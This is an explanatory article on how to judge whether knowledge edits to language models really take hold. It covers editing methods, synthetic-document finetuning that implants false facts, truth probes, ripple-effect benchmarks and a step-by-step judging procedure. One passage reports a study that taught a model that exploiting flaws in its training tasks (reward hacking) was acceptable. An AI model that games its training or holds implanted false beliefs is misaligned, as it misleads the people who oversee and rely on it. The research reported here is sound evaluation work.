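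$$M(q,c) = \log \frac{P_\theta(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c)}{P_\theta(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)}$$

Here $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the answer the unedited model gives without a passage, and $y_{\text{alt}}$ is the competing answer. A positive value means the model favours the competing answer, and a value far from zero means a confident choice. Anand kept the question, passage and both answers the same before and after editing.

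The main effect was not visible in the averages, because the model's answers shifted towards the passage for some facts and away from it for others. Anand therefore ranked the model's choices by confidence and checked how often the high-confidence ones were wrong. The error rate for the most confident quarter rose from 0.217 to 0.342, while the overall error rate rose much less. A system that answers only when the model is confident would lose much of its protection against wrong answers.

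The last column below shows the increase in average error over the unedited model. The average covers all such cut-offs, from answering only the questions the model is most confident about to answering all of them. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probability to ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
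| Random noise, matched in size to edits | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Strongest random noise | 37.25% | 26.0 | 0.088 |
| LoRA, gentle settings | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.7 | 0.164 |

Anand argues that the harm isn't just lost ability, relying mostly on the gentle LoRA run, which left MMLU unchanged. But that run also tripled perplexity, and random noise that raised perplexity to a similar level caused about four fifths as much harm. MEMIT is better evidence, because it did about as much harm as LoRA with only a small rise in perplexity.

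If a model edited with AlphaEdit follows passages more often than before in the passage version of SA-MCQ, the reason may be a change in how it treats all passages rather than a weakness in the edited facts. Running the same test on unedited facts, before and after editing, would reveal such a change.

### Measuring general ability beside the two tests

After 1,000 edits, three of the five combinations of model and editing method that Anand tested fell to about chance on MMLU (25% with four options): AlphaEdit on Qwen (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral-7B (24.25%), and a more aggressive LoRA on Mistral-7B (21.25%). Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and the standard check on neighbouring facts showed nothing unusual. Anand used 20,000 samples instead of 100,000 to estimate the statistics that AlphaEdit uses to protect existing knowledge, which may have made its collapse worse.

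A model damaged by editing can also appear unusually resistant to added passages. In tests by Park and colleagues, the editor EMMET had the highest success rate on Llama, 78.0%, when a sentence mentioned the old answer. But EMMET had also cut the model's MMLU score from 66.9% to 15.1% and its CommonsenseQA score from 74.5% to 0.9%, so the model had lost most of its ability to answer other questions.

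Every report of surface compliance or surface failure should therefore include general-ability scores for the unedited model and the exact edited weights used in the two tests. MMLU is a useful start, but perplexity and a set of open questions can reveal damage that MMLU misses, as the gentle LoRA run shows. If MMLU has fallen to near 25%, the SA-MCQ result is weak evidence about any particular edit.

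These checks need more than one run. When Anand applied the same 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen in three orders, its MMLU score was 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.75%. The score also varied with batch size: it was 57.5% with batches of 200 and 22.75% with batches of 50. Gu and colleagues also edited this Qwen model with AlphaEdit, so their results for it may depend on the order and batch size they used.

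## Settling a disagreement and judging the edit

When a model writes "John Russell Hind" but picks Aubert, repeating the two tests only confirms that its answers differ. Explaining the difference takes other evidence, such as whether the model uses the new fact in tasks where it isn't asked about the fact, and whether it keeps the fact when challenged. Its internal activations may also help. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) collected all three kinds of evidence for one set of implanted facts. They measured belief depth, which is how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training.

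### Twenty-four facts and three ways to implant them

The facts fall into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square) |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 (they rejected it) |
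| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The Assad government crushed the uprising of December 2024 (it fell) |

(The last group also includes the attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which really happened, so at least one of the "false" facts is true as printed.)

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true. They then tried to implant it in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in three ways:

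- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and they used the most effective one.
- AlphaEdit: they broke the description into single-sentence claims and turned each into an edit, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.
- Synthetic document finetuning (SDF): a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treat the fact as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. They trained the model on these and on an equal number of ordinary web pages.

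The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method links a short subject to a short object, and many of the claims, such as the exact margin of the Kansas vote, were too long for that. SDF also used far more data, about 20 million tokens per fact. AlphaEdit's poor results here are therefore weak evidence about how it would handle an edit as simple as changing Aubert to Hind.

### Using the fact in tasks and estimates

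Slocum and colleagues used three tests to measure what they call generality. For the cake fact, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to advise on safety rules for commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests includes a baking temperature, but the answer to each should depend on it. A judge model classified each response by whether it fitted the false fact or the true one better, and ambiguous responses didn't count.

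Prompting and SDF both did well on most facts, while AlphaEdit did poorly. One implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. When someone asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the SDF model recommended adding more and cited the invented researcher behind the claim. The AlphaEdit model discussed behavioural finance in general terms without mentioning the claim.

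Slocum and colleagues also varied how diverse the SDF documents were while keeping their number at 40,000. At one extreme, all were paraphrases of a single description. Greater diversity made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the fact in indirect ones. A model can therefore answer direct questions about a fact well and still make little use of it elsewhere.

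### Resisting a challenge

To test robustness, researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the implanted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

Prompted models often gave up the fact. SDF models mostly kept it, except for some of the egregious facts. After the warning about false training, the prompted and AlphaEdit models both said that Kansas voters had defeated the amendment, while the SDF model still said it had passed by 52% to 48%.

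The SDF model with the false law of gravity used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This resembles surface compliance, although neither test is multiple choice. The wording of the request may explain part of the difference. A request to find errors implies that the text contains some, so the model looks for the least plausible claim, whereas a physics problem gives it no reason to doubt the formula.

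A model can give the new answer to both open and multiple-choice questions while only pretending that the fact is true, so it is worth also challenging its answers. In a control experiment, Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that a fact was true. It scored well on both kinds of question, but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

Some challenges are too strong to be informative. A web search result giving the true account made SDF models much less likely to keep the false one, but a search result giving the false account swayed unedited models about as much. Longer reasoning was too weak a challenge. With up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, a Qwen model switched from one account to the other partway through in at most 10% of cases, whether it had started from the false fact or the true one.

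### Truth probes

A linear probe for truth takes the model's activations at the end of a statement, a vector $h$, and turns them into a probability that the statement is true:

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to statements they have labelled true or false. Slocum and colleagues used 200 statements about which category a thing belongs to, such as whether a named company is a company or a plant. None of the statements concerned the implanted facts. They then applied the probe to both answers to each multiple-choice question about an implanted fact. They counted the implant as successful if the probe labelled the false answer true and the true answer false.

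On this ordinary probe, SDF and prompting both succeeded for most facts outside the egregious group. But prompted models often abandon those facts under pressure, so passing the probe doesn't show that a model holds a fact firmly. The probe may only detect which answer the model treats as right in the current prompt. It also transferred poorly to statements written as chat replies, where it often classified the false facts as true even in the unedited model.

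The adversarial probe is a stricter test because its training includes implanted facts, so it can use any feature that distinguishes the false ones. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also included 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The probe detected most of the false facts SDF implanted, but missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

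A detectable difference need not mean that the model disbelieves the fact, because the probe might be picking up traces of how the model learned it. The implanted true facts guard against the simplest form of this problem, since a probe that only detected synthetic training would flag them too. But the synthetic documents also used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text. When Slocum and colleagues broke an adversarial probe down into more interpretable features, some of those features tracked whether something was normal or unusual, and a model can represent a claim as surprising while still treating it as true.

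The same problem would affect a probe for edited facts. AlphaEdit changes the activations at the subject's last token, so a probe could learn to recognise edits in general. To guard against this, the probe's training data should include edits that restate facts the model already knew.

### Limits on these measures

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a Jacobian lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they point towards, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words were common when the original Qwen3-8B processed a false fact from its prompt, but rare when an SDF model processed the false fact it had learned. The SDF model still represented other false facts as false.

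They also trained a model to act on any fact placed in its prompt without mentioning the prompt as the source. The training rewarded nearly the same behaviour their main test measured, and they warn that this makes the test harder to trust. An editor trained on SA-MCQ questions would have the same problem, because a good score would no longer be independent evidence that the edit worked.

Passing many behavioural tests also doesn't guarantee that a fact will shape later training as expected. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used SDF to teach a model that exploiting flaws in its training tasks was acceptable, so that learning to exploit them wouldn't make it behave worse in other situations. The model passed adapted versions of the belief-depth tests, including multiple choice. But after it learned to exploit the flaws, it behaved worse than models that had learned the same exploits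 without being taught that they were acceptable. SDF steered later training more predictably when it created a new association than when it had to override an old one, and most knowledge edits have to override an old one.

### Logical consequences

If a model has learned that Hind discovered 14 Irene, other answers should change too. RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests this in several ways. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, and they are easy to adapt to the asteroid:

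| Type of question | Prince | 14 Irene |
|---|---|---|
| One step beyond the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | What nationality was the discoverer of 14 Irene? |
| Another route to the subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Who discovered the asteroid named after the Greek goddess of peace? |
| Another name for the subject | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Who discovered minor planet 14? |
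| A relation that should not change | Who is Prince's mother? | Where in the solar system does 14 Irene orbit? |

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) also reports logical generalization, which covers facts that follow from the edit by a logical rule. For example, a list of Hind's discoveries should now include Irene.

Writing such questions by hand is slow. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, automated it by collecting related facts from DBpedia, extracting rules with a program called AMIE3, and having a language model write questions based on the rules. They tested three editors on GPT-2 models. The table gives some of their scores on questions from one dataset, measured by word overlap with the expected answer, where 100 is a perfect match:

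| Editor and model | Edited facts | Related facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 medium | 16.36 | 8.67 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, GPT-2 large | 24.58 | 0.45 |
| Knowledge Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 14.26 |

Moteu Ngoli and colleagues conclude that ROME and fine-tuning often fail to carry an edit over to related facts. The scores are weak support for this because most of the edits themselves failed, which left no change to carry over. On this dataset, no editor produced an exact match for more than 8% of the edited facts.

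Some of the rules are also unsound. One of them is

$$\text{spouse}(X, Y) \wedge \text{citizenship}(X, Z) \Rightarrow \text{nationality}(Y, Z)$$

By this rule, changing the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian should make her husband Australian. But a model that left him British would be reasoning correctly, because spouses often, but not always, share a citizenship. Other questions, such as the one about Carl Sagan's occupation, may not depend on any edit. This could explain the odd result for Knowledge Neurons, since an editor that changed very little would leave the answers to such questions intact.

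Good tests of consequences therefore need rules that hold without exception and edits that worked. The second requirement creates a selection problem when comparing editors. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scored related facts only for edits that passed an initial check, which left between 18 and 99 of 100 edits, depending on the model and method. An editor that succeeds only on easy facts could score higher on related facts than one that succeeds on nearly all edits.

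Asking the original question cannot replace these tests. *ForgetBench* (2026), which tracks edited facts through long sequences of edits, found that a model can keep its answer to the original question without equally flexible access to the fact.

### Whether an inconsistent model has a belief

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a model that uses the inverse-cube law in one setting and rejects it in another has any belief about gravity.

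On one view, known as interpretationism, a system has beliefs if assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers, they inferred a single number $z$, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision on prompt $j$, the formula is

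$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $a_j = 1$ means yes, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ describe how the model responds to that prompt. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of how highly capable models behave, at least in these settings.

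Critics argue that language models are too incoherent to have beliefs. As Smolin and Wilder summarize the argument, rewording a problem can lead a model to contradictory actions, its stated beliefs may not match what it does, and the probabilities it assigns break the rules of probability. On this view, a model that writes "Hind" and picks Aubert has two habits of response but no belief about 14 Irene. Smolin and Wilder reply that people are inconsistent in all these ways too.

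*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, treats consistent answers to related questions as the sign of a belief, and finds that larger models pass its consistency checks more often. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is more cautious about implanted facts. It considers doubts about role-play and context to apply to them as much as to any other apparent belief.

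The formula lets us test the idea on edited models. Each prompt has a threshold, the value of $z$ at which the model is equally likely to answer either way. Suppose a model writes "Hind" when $z$ is above 0.5 but picks "Hind" from a list of options only when $z$ is above 0.7. An edit that raises $z$ to 0.6 then produces surface compliance. If answers had no noise and the thresholds were the same for every fact, this model could never show surface failure, because any $z$ high enough for the choice would also be high enough for generation. If a model often shows both patterns, even after the options are swapped, a single degree of belief per fact doesn't explain its answers.

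Most decisions about an edit don't require settling the debate. A developer can state in which uses the model gave the new fact and in which it gave the old one.

### The judging procedure

The order of the steps matters because the early ones take little effort and can resolve the disagreement. Someone who starts by looking for a cause may end up trying to explain a disagreement that is only a scoring error.

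1. Rule out scoring errors. Read the whole output, accept other forms of the name, and record retractions.
2. Compare with the unedited model, using the same prompts. If it already gave the new answer, that answer is no evidence for the edit.
3. Swap the options. Count a choice only if it stays the same in both orders, then replace the old answer with another plausible name and repeat.
4. Test the fact in use. Ask about its consequences, set a task that depends on it, and challenge the answer. Do the same with similar facts that the model knew before editing, because it may handle those badly too.
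5. Measure general ability in the exact weights under test. Include the SA-MCQ template with unedited facts and some open questions.
6. Assign a cause. If two explanations still fit the results, report both.

The fifth step needs more than one benchmark. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, Anand's Qwen model had lost only about two points on MMLU, but its accuracy when answering from retrieved documents, some of them misleading, had fallen from 59.2% to 45.4%. Sutradhar and Roger found that SDF on a single fact made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, although the models' scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed.

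### What the results mean for different aims

The same pair of answers can be a good or bad result, depending on why the developer made the edit. In the table, "the answer" means the new answer in the first two columns and the answer the developer wants to remove in the last column.

| Result | Correcting an error | Replacing an outdated fact | Removing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates and chooses the answer | Likely success, if the unedited model did neither | Likely success, if the model still gives the old answer for earlier dates | Failure |
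| Generates but does not choose it | Works for direct questions, but the error may return when a prompt mentions it | Users get the current answer until an old document or option appears | Failure, because anyone can get the fact by asking |
| Chooses but does not generate it | Users still see the error, and the model may have recognised the right answer before the edit | Users still get outdated answers, but the edit may have partly worked | Incomplete, because the model may still hold the fact |
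| Neither | Failure | Failure | Possible success, if other wordings also fail to bring the fact back and the model still answers other questions |

When an edit replaces an outdated fact, the question should include a date in both tests. Without one, a model that picks a former leader for "Who is the head of the Scottish government?" may be answering about an earlier year, when that answer was correct. The question about 14 Irene doesn't need a date because an asteroid's discoverer doesn't change.

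### One asteroid edit from test to verdict

Suppose a developer edits a model to correct its answer from Aubert to Hind, and the two tests disagree. The results below are invented to show how the steps fit together.

| Step | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model writes "John Russell Hind" and stops | The generated answer is correct |
| Unedited model | It writes "Aubert" and picks Aubert in both orders | The edit changed the generated answer but not the choice |
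| Swapped options | The edited model picks Aubert in both orders, but picks Hind over Harding in both | The disagreement is surface compliance, and it depends on Aubert being an option |
| Use | The model names Hind in a museum caption and calls the discoverer English, but returns to Aubert when a user suggests him | The model can use the new fact, but a mention of Aubert can undo it |
| General ability | Scores on unedited facts in the same template fall from 94% to 93%, and MMLU and open questions barely change | General damage is an unlikely cause |

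Before assigning a cause, the developer should check whether the model is biased towards the name Aubert in general. Asked whether Hind or Aubert discovered 7 Iris, another of Hind's asteroids, the model picks Hind whichever name comes first, so the bias seems specific to 14 Irene. The model also rarely changes its correct answers to other questions about asteroids when a user suggests a wrong name.

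The two answers most likely disagree because the old association survived and still competes with the new one. Gu and colleagues infer from surface compliance that the old answer remains in the weights and that the model only mimics the target answer. The first inference seems right, but a model that uses Hind in a caption and can work out the discoverer's nationality is doing more than mimicking.

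The edit is a partial success as a correction. It would be good enough for a system that answers direct questions, but not for one that reads documents that might contain the wrong name. The developer could edit again with training examples that mention both names, but should then test with new wordings, because the model might have learned the old ones. The result of one edit doesn't show how often the editor leaves the old answer in place.

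### What a report on an editor should publish

Most of the uncertainty about published results comes from missing information that would have cost little to include. A report should give:

- The four counts for the edited model, with each edit also classified by what the unedited model did. Choices of "uncertain", unreadable replies and choices that change with the order need their own counts.
- The raw outputs for every question, in both option orders, so that others can score them differently.
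- The exact prompts, chat template, decoding method, output limit and matching rule.
- How many questions each filter removed, and which questions each percentage covers.
- Results on facts that the unedited model already knew, using the same two tests before and after editing.
- Scores for related facts over all edits, and over the edits that succeeded with every editor in the comparison.
- General-ability scores for the exact weights tested.
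- Results from several edit orders, with the batch size. MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate their changes by fixed formulas, so as Anand points out, repeating a run in the same order gives the same result and only looks like a replication.
- A control that separates the edited facts from the editing process. Anand trained each edit towards another fact's answer. After 100 edits with an aggressive version of LoRA, this caused as much of the change he was studying as the real edits did, so he treated that result as a side effect of fine-tuning.
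- Whether the developers used any of the tests, or questions like them, to train the editor or choose its settings.
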